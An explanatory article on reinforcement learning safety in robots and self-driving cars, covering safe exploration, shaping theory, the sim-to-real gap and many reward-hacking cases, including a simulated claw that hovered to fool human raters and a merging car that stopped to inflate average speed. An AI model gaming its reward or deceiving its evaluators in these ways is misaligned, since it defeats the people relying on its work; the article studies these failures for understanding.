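# Unexpected and dangerous behaviour from reinforcement learning in robots and self-driving cars, and the problem of safe exploration

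## How trial-and-error training works and where its dangers come from

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a machine improves by trial and error, without being given the right answers in advance. After each action the machine receives a number called the reward, and training makes it more likely to choose actions that lead to more reward. Engineers use RL to train four-legged robots to walk over rough ground, robot hands to turn objects and drones to race, and researchers have spent years trying to apply it to cars.

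When an attempt goes badly, a program learning a video game by trial and error loses a few points, but a robot or a car can break itself or injure someone. This can happen during training, because the machine has to try actions whose results are unknown. Researchers call the problem of learning without such harm safe exploration. A machine may also finish training with a strange or harmful behaviour that happens to score well, which is called reward hacking.

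### The loop of trying and updating

A small wheeled robot, for example, might have to cross a warehouse to reach its charging dock. Its sensors measure its position, heading, speed and distance to the nearest obstacles ten times a second. These readings make up the state (strictly, a partial view of it, since sensors miss things). The robot responds to each state with an action, here a steering angle and a throttle setting. The rule that turns states into actions is called the policy. In most current systems it is a neural network, a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, so the robot drives randomly at first.

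A person writes the reward function, the formula that calculates the robot's reward after each step. Suppose it gives 100 points for reaching the dock and subtracts 1 for every step and 50 for touching a shelf. The total over one attempt is called the return. A careful route of 60 steps scores 100 − 60 = 40. A shortcut of 30 steps that brushes one shelf scores 100 − 30 − 50 = 20. The goal of training is the highest average return, so with these numbers the robot should end up favouring the careful route.

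Most algorithms also discount, which means that they count later rewards for less:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1, and its value affects safety. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision 100 steps ahead (ten seconds, for this robot) keeps 37% of its weight, so the 50-point penalty counts as about 18 points. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the penalty counts as roughly a thousandth of a point, so it has almost no effect on what the robot learns to do until the collision is much closer.

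Training repeats one cycle. The robot makes an attempt with its current policy while a computer records every state, action and reward. The algorithm then compares each action's results with its prediction and adjusts the weights so that actions with better results than predicted become more probable. Learning to drive takes millions of interactions, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey of traffic modelling. At ten steps a second, each million steps would take the warehouse robot about 28 hours of continuous driving.

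### Exploration

If the robot always repeated the best action found so far, it would settle on the first route that reached the dock and never find a shorter one. So the algorithm sometimes makes it try a different action, which is called exploration. The common methods of exploration are crude.

When a robot chooses from a short list of actions (left, right, forward, back), it usually explores using a method called epsilon-greedy. With a small probability, written $\varepsilon$, the algorithm picks an action at random from the whole list; otherwise it picks the one with the highest estimated value. When the actions are continuous, such as a steering angle, the algorithm adds a random number to the policy's output, typically drawing a new number at every step from a bell curve centred on zero.

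Adding new random noise to a robot's commands at every step works well in simulation but can wreck hardware. Raffin, Kober and Stulp (2020), in *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, tried it on the neck of a humanoid robot, which four tendons pull into position. They had to stop early because the rapid jitter in the commands was damaging the tendons through friction on their bearings and would have snapped them. They fixed this by making the noise a function of the robot's state and redrawing that function only every few steps, so that similar states produced similar deviations between redraws. After two hours of training on the real neck, the mean error was below 3 millimetres and 3 degrees.

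Smoother noise brings its own risk, though, because it carries a robot farther. López and Cruz (2026), in *Fade to... Red?*, drove a simulated arm with nothing but noise for 50 steps at a time. The gripper's greatest distance from its starting point averaged 24.5 cm with independent ("white") noise and 61.4 cm with "red" noise, in which each value stays close to the one before. Red noise also produced only a nineteenth of the jerk. In full training runs on four simulated tasks, it learned somewhat faster on average, and López and Cruz recommend fading towards it as the default. They add that strongly correlated noise can drive a robot into the edges of its workspace. With independent steering noise, the wheeled robot would wobble along its usual line, because the noise mostly cancels out. Correlated noise would hold its wheels to one side for a second or two, which could take it into a new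 aisle or into a shelf. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, had already warned that exploration which follows a coherent plan over a longer time could do more harm than random movements.

### Walking along a cliff

A small example from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* makes the penalty for exploration easy to calculate. Gymnasium's ready-made software version, *Cliff Walking*, uses a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns. The learner starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right corner. The ten cells between them are a cliff. The learner loses 1 point for each step and 100 for stepping off the cliff, which also puts it back at the start.

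The shortest safe path goes up one row, along the edge and down again. It takes 13 steps, for a return of −13. A path along the top row takes 17 steps, for a return of −17, so the path along the edge is better when exploration is switched off.

Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, reach different answers here. Both keep a table of 192 estimates of future return, one for each of the 4 actions in each of the 48 cells. After every step, both move the entry for the last action part of the way towards a target, which is the reward just received plus an estimate for the next cell. They differ only in how they calculate the estimate for the next cell.

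- Q-learning uses the best action available in the next cell: $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$.
- Sarsa uses the action that the learner actually takes next, random or otherwise: $r + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$. (The name strings together state, action, reward, state, action.)

If $\varepsilon$ stays fixed at 0.1, each of the four actions is chosen at random with probability 0.1 / 4 = 0.025. On a cell next to the cliff, one of those actions is fatal. Q-learning's target omits this risk because it uses only the value of the best action, which on an edge cell is to keep going right. The table therefore converges on the correct values for a learner that never acts at random, and the learner follows the edge. As long as exploration continues, it steps off the cliff on average once in every forty edge steps.

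Sarsa's target includes the slips, so the next action from an edge cell is sometimes the step into the cliff, and its value of −100 or worse lowers the estimate for moving onto the edge. A crossing along the edge passes ten cells, so the chance of at least one fall is about $1 - 0.975^{10}$, or 22%. Falls therefore lose more than 22 points per crossing on average, while taking the top row loses 4 extra points. Sarsa learns a longer path through the upper part of the grid and collects more reward during training than Q-learning, even though Q-learning's policy would score higher without slips. If $\varepsilon$ shrinks gradually to zero, both end up on the short path.

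The chance of falling within 100 steps along the edge is $1 - 0.975^{100}$, or about 92%. A wheeled robot making ten decisions a second beside an open loading bay takes 100 steps in ten seconds. To reduce that risk to 1%, $\varepsilon$ would have to be about 0.0004. The robot would then take a random action only about once every four minutes, which is almost always too rare for practical training.

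The start cell lies beside the cliff, so even Sarsa's learner has a one in forty chance of falling each time it acts from there. The reward function includes the 100-point penalty from the beginning, but neither table contains any information about the cliff until the learner has gone over it, so the penalty can only influence behaviour after a fall.

### Three sources of danger

The reward in the cliff example was sound, because it penalised falling so heavily that a policy that maximised it would never fall. All the harm came from the trials the agent made while learning. OpenAI released *Safety Gym*, a set of test environments for this problem, in 2019 with a more physical example, in which a factory arm learning to assemble parts may start by flailing at random, and people may be standing next to it. A barrier is enough to protect people from one arm in one place, but there is no equivalent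 for a car on a public road.

A poorly chosen reward can also cause unwanted behaviour. If the penalty for touching a shelf in the warehouse example is cut from 50 points to 10, the careful route still returns 40, but the shortcut now returns 100 − 30 − 10 = 60. Training that works perfectly will then produce a robot that scrapes a shelf on every trip, and more training will make it do so more reliably. Researchers distinguish the true reward, which is what the designers want, from the proxy reward, which is the measurable stand-in that the algorithm optimises. Reward hacking is behaviour, such as scraping the shelf, that earns a high proxy reward but serves the true aim badly.

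Danger can also come from a difference between the conditions in which the robot learned and those in which it works. Suppose it learned beside the loading bay on a dry floor, its reward is sensible, and exploration is now switched off. Driving along the edge is the right policy on that floor, and the robot never falls. On a wet floor, its wheels can slip sideways and send it over the edge, just as a random action could.

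Amodei and colleagues gave these problems their usual names in the safety literature. They sorted accidents by where in the process things go wrong, and illustrated each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. In reward hacking the designer has written down the wrong objective, and harm follows "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data": a robot paid for seeing no mess shuts its eyes. In safe exploration the objective may be correct, and the harm happens on the way to learning it, as when the robot experiments with mopping and puts a wet mop into an electrical socket. Distributional shift is their term for a changed world, such as a robot that brings cleaning methods from an office to a factory floor. (Their list has two more entries: side effects that the objective never mentions, like a broken vase, and objectives too expensive to check often.)

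Separating the two problems is useful because fixing one does not fix the other. Even with a bigger penalty for the socket, the robot still has to try the socket to learn about the penalty. Blocking every dangerous trial would not remove flaws in the reward that the robot could exploit. In practice the problems overlap, since the robot also finds loopholes in the reward by exploring.

Amodei and colleagues observe that engineers often handle dangerous trials by hard-coding an escape. For example, when a learning helicopter gets too close to the ground, a fixed routine takes over and makes it climb. This works when there are few ways to fail and the designers know every one in advance. For harder cases, they list several broader approaches: learning from demonstrations, exploring only where every mistake is recoverable, letting a trusted policy or a person veto actions, and moving the exploration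 into a simulator. Robotics has relied most heavily on simulators.

### What simulation removes and what it leaves

A simulated robot can fall a million times at no cost beyond electricity, and it learns faster than a real one. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes simulators that run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors, faster than real time. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues (2024) graded published systems from "simulation only" to "commercial product" and found that the more mature ones had mostly learned in simulation and then run on the real machine with no further training. Simulation has also become a standard tool for humanoids, according to *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026).

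Driving is a partial exception, because much of the learning starts from recordings of human drivers. In 2024, Tang and colleagues still described RL for city driving as limited to simulation and strictly confined field tests. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) calls unconstrained trial and error on the road unacceptable, and describes hybrids in which a policy first imitates human drivers and RL then refines it. The robotaxi company Waymo has published one such method, which used more than 100,000 miles of real-world driving data.

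Trials that would be dangerous in the real world do no harm as long as learning stays in the simulator. The reward problem remains, because the same formula scores the simulated robot. It may even get worse, since a robot that can easily make a few million attempts is more likely to find loopholes in the formula.

The problem of a changed world becomes unavoidable when every policy moves from a simulator to the real world. The difference between the two is called the simulation-to-reality gap. Aljalbout and colleagues measure it by how far apart the next states are when the simulator and the real world start from the same state and the same action, and by how far apart the sensor readings are. They distinguish it from the performance gap, $|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|$, where $J$ is the average return of a policy $\pi$. If the warehouse robot averages 40 points in simulation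 and 10 on the real floor, its performance gap is 30. No simulator can close the simulation-to-reality gap completely, but a policy that tolerates the differences can still keep the performance gap small.

Most differences between simulation and reality have ordinary causes. Real motors respond late, battery voltage drops under load, surfaces deform on contact, gears wear, and messages between components get lost. Simulated people also tend to move in fixed patterns, which is a serious flaw when training a machine that will work among real people.

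A policy may also learn to score well by exploiting a mistake in the simulated physics, and Aljalbout and colleagues warn that such a policy can endanger the robot and anyone near it. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) documents an extreme case in which the simulators were neural networks trained on 10,000 recorded moments of a four-legged robot walking, none of which was a fall. Policies trained in these simulators fell in at most 0.2% of simulated episodes, but in all 80 episodes under actual physics. This is similar to reward hacking, except that the fault is in the model of the world and the reward may be good.

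It also brings back some of the original difficulty, because a simulator built from recordings needs recordings of failure. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) reports a version of this problem with Digit, a humanoid robot made by Agility Robotics. The team's policy failed outright when the real robot had to walk backwards. They meant to correct the simulator with data from the hardware, but the data contained no successful backward walking, and they found no adjustment that made the simulated robot fall the way the real one did.

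The usual defence is domain randomisation, in which engineers vary the simulator's friction, masses, delays and other properties during training so that the policy has to work across a range of conditions. This can be effective. *AGILE* (2026), which describes a training workflow for humanoids, traced most failures during development to badly modelled motors and contacts and to motions too aggressive for real motors. With randomisation and penalties on violent movement, all five of its tasks ran on real robots, but randomisation only covers the differences that someone thought to vary.

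Some learning therefore still has to happen on the machine, where the full exploration problem remains. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, calls large-scale random exploration on physical robots generally impractical and describes methods that start with human demonstrations and have a person correct the robot as it practises. In 2024 Tang and colleagues found that most areas of robotics lacked automatic mechanisms for safe exploration, so the only available substitute was a person standing by to intervene.

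## A bicycle that rode in circles and walkers that stopped using their feet

An early and often-quoted case of reward hacking involves a simulated bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a learner to keep the bicycle upright while riding it to a particular place. They used a version of Sarsa, the more cautious of the two methods in the cliff example.

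Martin (2003) used the same task in *The Essential Dynamics Algorithm*. The goal is 1 km away. The learner receives the bicycle's lean, the handlebar angle, the speed at which both are changing, and the direction of the goal. It can twist the handlebars and shift the rider's weight sideways, and the simulator adds random wobble to the shift. If the bicycle leans more than 12 degrees, it falls and the attempt ends. A rider who does nothing falls after 1.74 seconds on average.

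A beginner like this will almost never reach the goal by luck. If the only reward is at the goal, the early attempts all go unrewarded and the algorithm has nothing to learn from. The usual solution is reward shaping, giving extra reward for intermediate steps. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the learner for driving towards the goal but "did not punish it for driving away from ..." (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). The bicycle rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

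To illustrate the fault with made-up numbers, suppose the bicycle starts 1 km from the goal, earns 1 point for each metre it moves nearer and loses none for moving away. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000 points once. If the bicycle instead rides in a circle that takes it 10 m nearer and then 10 m back, it earns 10 points on every lap and can repeat this indefinitely. After 100 laps, or about 3 km of riding, it has earned the same 1,000 points and is still 1 km from the goal.

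The straight ride earns a full point per metre and the circle only about a third of a point, so the circle earns more in total only because it never ends. If rewards are discounted by 1% with every metre, the straight ride is worth about 100 points and the endless circle about 32, so a perfect learner would ride to the goal even under this faulty reward. But a beginner that cannot yet hold a straight line still collects points for circling, and the reward includes no penalty for it.

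Any reward that counts progress but ignores its undoing has this flaw. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a nearly identical case in the computer game StarCraft II. The designers of a training environment rewarded a team of learners for damaging enemy units, including their energy shields, some of which grow back. The learners stopped finishing off enemies with such shields and instead repeatedly let the shields recover and damaged them again.

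*Problem and Setup*, a hobbyist's project log, describes a small real robot, guided by a camera, that also first learned to drive in circles for as long as it had room. This satisfied the reward as written, so the builder added a small penalty that kept growing unless the robot drove straight.

### A bonus that circling cannot collect

For the bicycle, the obvious repair is to make each metre lost cost as much as a metre gained earns. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved a general version of this. Choose any function $\Phi$ that gives every state a number, called its potential. For each move from a state $s$ to the next state $s'$, add the bonus

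$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The policies that are best with this bonus are exactly those that were best without it.

For the bicycle, let the potential be minus the distance to the goal in metres, and let $\gamma = 1$. Riding from 1,000 m to 990 m from the goal earns a bonus of −990 − (−1,000) = +10, and riding back earns −10. Any full lap earns a total bonus of zero because the total depends only on where the lap starts and ends.

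With discounting, the bonuses still cancel. Over an attempt of $T$ steps the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

since each potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The term $\Phi(s_0)$ belongs to the starting position, which the learner cannot change. The other term disappears if the attempt goes on for ever (as long as the potentials stay within bounds), or if the end state has a potential of zero.

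Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$ per step and a bicycle stands still 1,000 m from the goal. It earns a bonus of 0.99 × (−1,000) + 1,000 = +10 at every step, for a discounted total of 10 / (1 − 0.99) = 1,000. A bicycle that rides from there to the goal also collects a discounted total bonus of exactly 1,000, as does one that falls over halfway, provided a fall counts as an end state with potential zero. The bonus favours none of them, so the original reward has to supply the reason to ride to the goal and stay upright.

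Klassen gives the proof in a few lines. If $Q^*(s,a)$ is the best return available after taking action $a$ in state $s$, the bonus changes it to $Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. Every action in a given state loses the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. The same subtraction holds for any policy, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal. When $\gamma$ is exactly 1, the theorem also assumes that every attempt eventually ends.

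The bonus helps because the agent receives it early. Wiewiora (2011) proved that, for several algorithms that learn a table of values, adding the bonus has the same effect on learning as filling the table with the potentials at the start. A potential is therefore a first guess at how good a state is. Klassen gives an example on a grid where a move succeeds 80% of the time and each step loses the agent a point. Each square of progress takes about 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 moves, so a sensible potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. A bad guess can slow learning, but it cannot change which policy is best.

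Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that adding any other kind of bonus may make a worse policy look best unless one assumes more about the task. Rescaling the whole reward by a positive factor is harmless. They traced several known "bugs" in shaping to bonuses of the wrong form.

### Why the bicycle kept circling

The theorem concerns the best policy, which a learner may never find. Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle did reach the goal, but by Martin's account it needed 1,700 attempts to ride stably and 4,200 to get there for the first time. Even then, the learned policies tended to steer it in circles that drifted towards the goal, and it travelled about 7 km to reach a point 1 km away. Cook (2004), in *It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle*, also notes that with this method the bicycle still failed to ride in a straight line.

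DeepMind (2020) attributes behaviour of this kind to a badly specified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm. That explanation fits the first circles, which the reward encouraged, but it fits the later ones less well, because other methods rode the same bicycle almost straight. Martin's learner fell 40 to 60 times and then rode directly to the goal. Its shaping reward decreased with the square of the angle to the goal and with ten times the square of the lean. Martin also tried simple control rules with random settings, and between 0.3% and 0.55% of them reached the goal consistently. More than half of those took a path within 1% of the best published length. So good policies were simple and not especially rare, but the 1998 method had trouble finding them.

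Lagoudakis and Parr, in *Model-Free Least Squares Policy Iteration*, used a bonus close to the safe form, 1% of the net change in distance to the goal. Their successful policies travelled about 1 km in total. The theorem does not strictly cover this bonus, because they discounted future rewards but left the factor $\gamma$ out of the bonus. A bicycle that goes 10 m towards the goal and then 10 m back gains the bonus before losing it, so the loss is discounted more. If rewards lose 1% of their weight per metre, the bicycle ends up ahead by the bonus for 0.9 m of progress. This gain was evidently too small to matter here.

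Lagoudakis and Parr admit to "some slight unease" about how much shaping and tuning the bicycle needed. To check that the bonus alone did not explain the success, they reran the training with a discount factor of zero, so that only the immediate reward counted, and the bicycle crashed at once every time.

About twenty years after the first experiments, newer algorithms learned to balance and steer to the target without shaping. Current work aims to control real bicycles. CycleRL, a framework by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), trains a policy in simulation with one reward that combines balance, speed and steering, and relies on domain randomisation to transfer it to hardware.

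According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful uses of RL in robotics have relied on simpler direct bonuses, which lack this guarantee. The paper compares both kinds of shaping on a simulated running humanoid. The potential-based version learned only slightly faster, but it was easier to tune because it was less sensitive to how heavily the engineers weighted each term.

The theorem also does not help if the original reward is wrong, because it preserves the best policy under that reward, including any loophole the policy exploits. It does not prevent falls during learning, as Martin's 40 to 60 falls show. It also takes the rules of the environment as given, although many of the strangest robot behaviours come from those rules.

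### Missing rules and faulty physics

Simulated walking tasks usually end an attempt when the robot's torso drops below a set height. This saves computing time. It also makes learning easier, because without the cut-off a robot that walks well for ten seconds and then thrashes on the floor would get a poor score for the good steps too. Batra and colleagues (2024) removed the cut-off from a humanoid task to see what would happen, and Dharna and colleagues describe the experiment.

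The algorithm in this experiment collected as many different ways of moving as it could and sorted them by the fraction of time each foot spent on the ground. It seemed impossible for a walker to score zero for both feet. Without the cut-off, the humanoid immediately fell over and learned to push itself along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and both feet off the ground almost the whole time.

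A simulated six-legged robot had done something similar years earlier, flipping onto its back and moving quickly without its feet touching the ground. Its controller came from an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps and varies the best of many candidates, so this behaviour can arise without RL.

Neither machine broke a rule. The designers had assumed that walking involves feet, and once the height limit was gone, nothing in the humanoid's task required it. (The experiment also looked for unusual movement on purpose, so it gives no idea how often ordinary training would produce a hip slide.)

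In other cases the fault is in the simulated physics. Baker and colleagues (2020) trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated yard with movable boxes, ramps and walls. In the first version the yard had no edge, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. The researchers enclosed the yard and added a penalty for leaving it. The hiders then learned to barricade themselves in, and the seekers learned to use ramps to get over the barricades.

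Later the seekers learned "box surfing", which meant climbing from a ramp onto a box and riding it to the hiders' shelter. This worked because the simulator let players apply a force to themselves even when they weren't standing on the ground, so a player on top of a box could move both itself and the box. The hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner of the yard at the right angle to force it through the wall, where the seekers could no longer use it.

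The reward here reasonably encouraged hiders to stay hidden and seekers to find them. Dharna and colleagues therefore distinguish flaws in the reward from flaws in the environment, though they admit the line is blurry. The distinction matters to engineers because a better reward would not have stopped the surfing, and the simulator itself needed fixing. A surfing policy would have been useless on a real robot, which needs something to push against.

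Moving to real hardware removes the simulator's errors, but it gives an optimiser new things to exploit. Bird and Layzell (2002) used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a real circuit that was meant to generate a steady 25 kHz signal. The winning circuit scored almost perfectly but did not oscillate stably. It had become a radio receiver, with its wiring acting as an aerial that picked up signals from computers in the laboratory. These signals looked steady enough over the two milliseconds in which the researchers measured them.

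### The claw in front of the camera

If a formula misses what people want, people can judge the behaviour directly instead. In 2017 researchers tried this with a simulated robot hand that had to grasp an object. The system showed a person two short clips at a time, and the person picked the one that looked closer to success. The system learned a reward function from many such choices and used it to train the policy.

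The human evaluators saw the scene from a single camera. When the hand hovered between the camera and the object, it looked as if it were holding the object, so they preferred those clips. The learned reward then favoured that position, training made it more common, and the hand never learned to grasp. The researchers, quoted by Dharna and colleagues, say that such policies "trick the evaluators". This can happen without any intention to deceive, because hovering is much easier than grasping and looked the same from that angle.

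The researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. Human approval is still a proxy reward, though, and it can only reflect what people can see.

### Errors in a learned world model

Some systems replace the hand-written simulator with a world model, a neural network that has learned to predict what happens next. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) built one for a scene from the game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs at the player. One network compressed each image into a short code, a second predicted the next code, and a small controller trained entirely inside these predictions.

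The controller scored well by moving in ways that kept the monsters from firing. Sometimes its movements made a fireball vanish as it was forming, which can't happen in the real game. The controller had access to the prediction network's internal memory, and it had found movements that led to situations the network predicted wrongly.

Any search for the best score tends to pick out errors that raise the score. Suppose 1,000 policies are all really worth 0 points, and a world model misjudges each one at random, typically by about 10 points in either direction. The policy with the highest predicted score will appear to be worth about 32. Searching a million policies raises that predicted score to nearly 50, but the chosen policy is still worth 0.

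A world model's errors do more harm than random errors would, because they cluster in situations missing from its training data, and an optimiser can steer into those situations. The learned simulators for legged robots in the previous section failed in the same way, because their training data contained no falls. To counter this, Ha and Schmidhuber made the model's predictions more random, so that a trick that depended on one precise error stopped working reliably. Too much randomness makes the game too hard to learn from, so the amount has to be tuned.

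### Twenty-six stories and no denominator

Many of these cases come from *AI Finds A Way* (August 2026), in which Dharna and colleagues collected 26 anecdotes representing the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen are new first-hand accounts. The rest come from published interviews, papers and blog posts, and for some of these the collectors asked the original researchers for details. They mostly left out tests designed to see whether a model would deceive or threaten someone, because they wanted surprises from research with other aims. The collection also covers games, language models and scientific discovery, and some of the surprises are welcome, such as a brilliant move in the board game Go.

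These stories were included because they are surprising, and nobody submits an account of a robot that learned to walk as intended. If the 26 stories came out of 1,000 training runs, the rate would be 2.6%, and if they came out of a million, it would be 0.0026%. The collection gives no way to tell which is closer. It calls unexpected behaviour "commonplace in modern AI", which may well be true, but 26 selected cases cannot establish it.

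The selection may also leave out cases. An exploit that looks like success can go unnoticed, as the claw's might have if nobody had checked whether it was holding anything. People also rarely publish faults that they fix quickly.

The anecdotes are better evidence about causes, because in several of them the researchers changed one thing and the behaviour stopped. A learner playing *Pokémon Red*, for example, earned reward for seeing new images, so it stayed in the first town in front of animated flowers and water. When its developer raised the threshold for what counted as new, the learner explored the map. This small experiment identifies the cause fairly convincingly. It also matters that very different algorithms found the same kind of trick, as with the humanoid on its hips and the upside-down six-legged robot.

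The stories support the claim that training will tend towards a loophole if it earns more reward than the intended behaviour and the learner can find it. Working out how often a typical robot project leaves such a loophole open would take a count of all runs, including those where nothing unusual happened. The humanoid, the six-legged robot and the claw were also all simulated, so their stories give little idea of how often real robots hurt people.

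### Penalties for odd gaits, and rewards written by language models

Engineers who train walking robots expect ugly solutions and usually add penalties to the reward in advance. A typical formula is

$$r = r_{\text{task}} - w_1\sum_i \tau_i^2 - w_2\sum_i (a_{i,t}-a_{i,t-1})^2$$

Here $\tau_i$ is the torque in joint $i$, so the first penalty discourages effort. The second discourages jerky movement by comparing each joint's command $a_i$ with the one before it. Squaring the difference penalizes large jumps far more than small ones. A command that flips between +1 and −1 changes by 2 at every step, which gives a squared difference of 4, while one that changes by 0.1 gives 0.01. If the task reward is 1 per step and $w_2$ is 0.1, this penalty reduces the reward to 0.6 for the shaking robot and 0.999 for the smooth one.

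These effort penalties are meant to change which policy is best, because the designers prefer a gait that spares the motors. They are not potential-based, and should not be, unlike a shaping bonus, which should guide learning without changing the best policy.

Badly chosen weights in the reward can also cause failures. Suppose walking earns 1 point per step and uses 4 units of effort, while standing still earns 0.2 for being roughly upright and uses none. If $w_1$ is the penalty per unit of effort, walking scores higher only while $1 - 4w_1 > 0.2$, or $w_1 < 0.2$. Above that, the robot learns to stand still. Some researchers therefore train on the task alone first and add the other terms later.

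Effort and smoothness penalties would also encourage a walker to slide along on its hips if that is smooth and takes little effort. To prevent this, engineers have to target the behaviour specifically, for instance by penalising contact between the ground and anything other than the feet, or by putting the height cut-off back.

Language models now do some of this work. In Eureka, a system that Nvidia and several universities presented in 2023, the language model GPT-4 writes the reward function as code. The system trains a policy in simulation with each candidate function, then gives GPT-4 the results and prompts it to write a better one. Its successor, DrEureka (2024), applied the method to real robots, including a four-legged one that balanced on a yoga ball. DrEureka's prompt includes safety instructions as well as the task, and the language model also chooses the ranges for domain randomisation.

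This saves a great deal of manual tuning, but reward hacking is still possible. Eureka picks the best candidate reward using a task score that people supply, so a loophole in that score can affect which reward it picks. Because it compares the candidates in a simulator, it could also pick a reward that leads to something like box surfing. Safety instructions may help with faults that engineers already know about, such as violent motor commands. To catch other faults, someone still has to watch what the trained robot does, first in simulation and then on hardware, rather than rely on its score.

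## The merging car that stopped to raise the average speed

Collected stories show that reward hacking happens, but not what makes it more likely. To study what does, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) deliberately wrote nine flawed rewards for *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* and trained neural networks of different sizes on them. One of their cases involves self-driving cars merging onto a motorway.

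The simulation runs in Flow, an extension of the traffic simulator SUMO, and models a straight carriageway with an on-ramp. Most of the cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for human driving in which each driver goes as fast as possible but slows down when the car in front gets too close. A network trained with RL controls the other cars by setting their acceleration. It receives the position and speed of each car it controls and of the cars directly ahead and behind. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses a version in which the network takes in 50 numbers and outputs ten accelerations at each of 300 steps.

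The true reward favours short commutes and gentle acceleration. The proxy reward replaces commute time with the average speed of all the cars. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, give speed or commute time a weight of 1, acceleration a weight of 1 and the gap to the car in front a weight of 0.1. The two rewards differ in only one term, and the replacement looks reasonable because people usually get home sooner when traffic moves fast.

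Small networks learned to merge, which slightly slowed the cars on the main road. Larger networks stopped their car on the ramp and left it there.

A made-up example with 20 cars shows why. If they all merge and drive at 25 m/s, the average speed is 25 m/s. If one car stays stopped on the ramp, the other 19 don't have to make room for it and might drive at 30 m/s, which makes the average 19 × 30 / 20 = 28.5 m/s. The proxy reward goes up even though the stopped car never arrives. The other cars only need to exceed 26.3 m/s for the stop to raise the average. With 100 cars, 25.3 m/s would be enough, so the speed gain needed shrinks as the number of cars grows.

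The stopped car eventually makes the average commute longer. On a 1.5 km stretch, the trip takes 60 seconds at 25 m/s and 50 seconds at 30 m/s. The 19 moving cars save 190 seconds in total, so the average commute is longer than with merging only once the stopped car has waited 250 seconds. The average then keeps growing for as long as the car stays stopped.

### Nine flawed rewards

Pan and colleagues distinguish three mistakes that a designer can make, and their four traffic proxies cover all of them.

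- **Wrong weights.** The formula contains the right things but gives some of them too little weight. One traffic proxy penalised acceleration too lightly, and another did the same with lane changes.
- **Wrong concept.** The formula measures something related to the aim, such as average speed in place of commute time.
- **Wrong scope.** The formula measures the right thing in too small an area. One proxy counted speed only near the merge. A city that monitors only its highways could make the same mistake and push congestion onto local streets.

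The light penalty on acceleration did no harm. With each of the other three, the true reward fell suddenly as the networks got larger, at the size where the cars' behaviour changed.

The remaining five proxies came from a simulated pandemic, an insulin controller and the Atari game Riverraid. When the pandemic reward ignored political cost, larger versions of the policy learned to impose restrictions while hospitals were still fairly empty, and this change was also sudden. The insulin controller's true reward declined without a sudden change. The other three proxies caused no decline in true reward. In total, five of the nine proxies lowered the true reward, and four caused a sudden change.

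Those counts depend on what the researchers call the true reward. In the insulin task, Pan and colleagues trained the controller to reduce health risk but took the patient's expected costs as the true reward. The larger networks kept patients safer, but the extra insulin they used cost more than the emergency visits it prevented. Later work on the same simulator made health the true reward and cost the proxy, which many people would find more natural.

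Because the behaviour changes suddenly with network size, an engineer who tests several small networks and finds that they all merge normally will get no warning about a larger one. It is a little surprising that stopping required a larger network, since standing still is about the simplest thing a car can do. The network may need the extra capacity to hold a car on the ramp without also stopping cars on the main road, and to connect one car's braking with a gain in speed elsewhere. The experiment identifies the threshold but doesn't test explanations for it.

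Network size is only a rough measure of how capable a learner is, so Pan and colleagues also varied the precision of its actions and the length of its training. In the traffic task, they rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. With finer steps, the proxy reward stayed about the same while the true reward fell. They tested training time in Riverraid, with a reward that penalised jerky movement too lightly. Longer training first raised both rewards, then kept raising the proxy while the true reward dropped. Their summary of the nine proxies lists an Atari reward of this type as harmless because larger networks did not do worse on it. Apparently, a proxy that causes no problem as networks get larger can still cause one as training gets longer.

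### Trying to detect the stopped car

On a real road, the true reward may be available only occasionally or not at all. Pan and colleagues therefore set up a detection task called Polynomaly. The detector gets a trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable but not outstanding, and must classify an unknown policy as acceptable or problematic.

Their detectors run the unknown policy and, every ten steps in the traffic tasks, give the trusted policy the same situation. They measure the distance between the two policies' action probabilities each time, then combine these distances into one score by taking their average or range.

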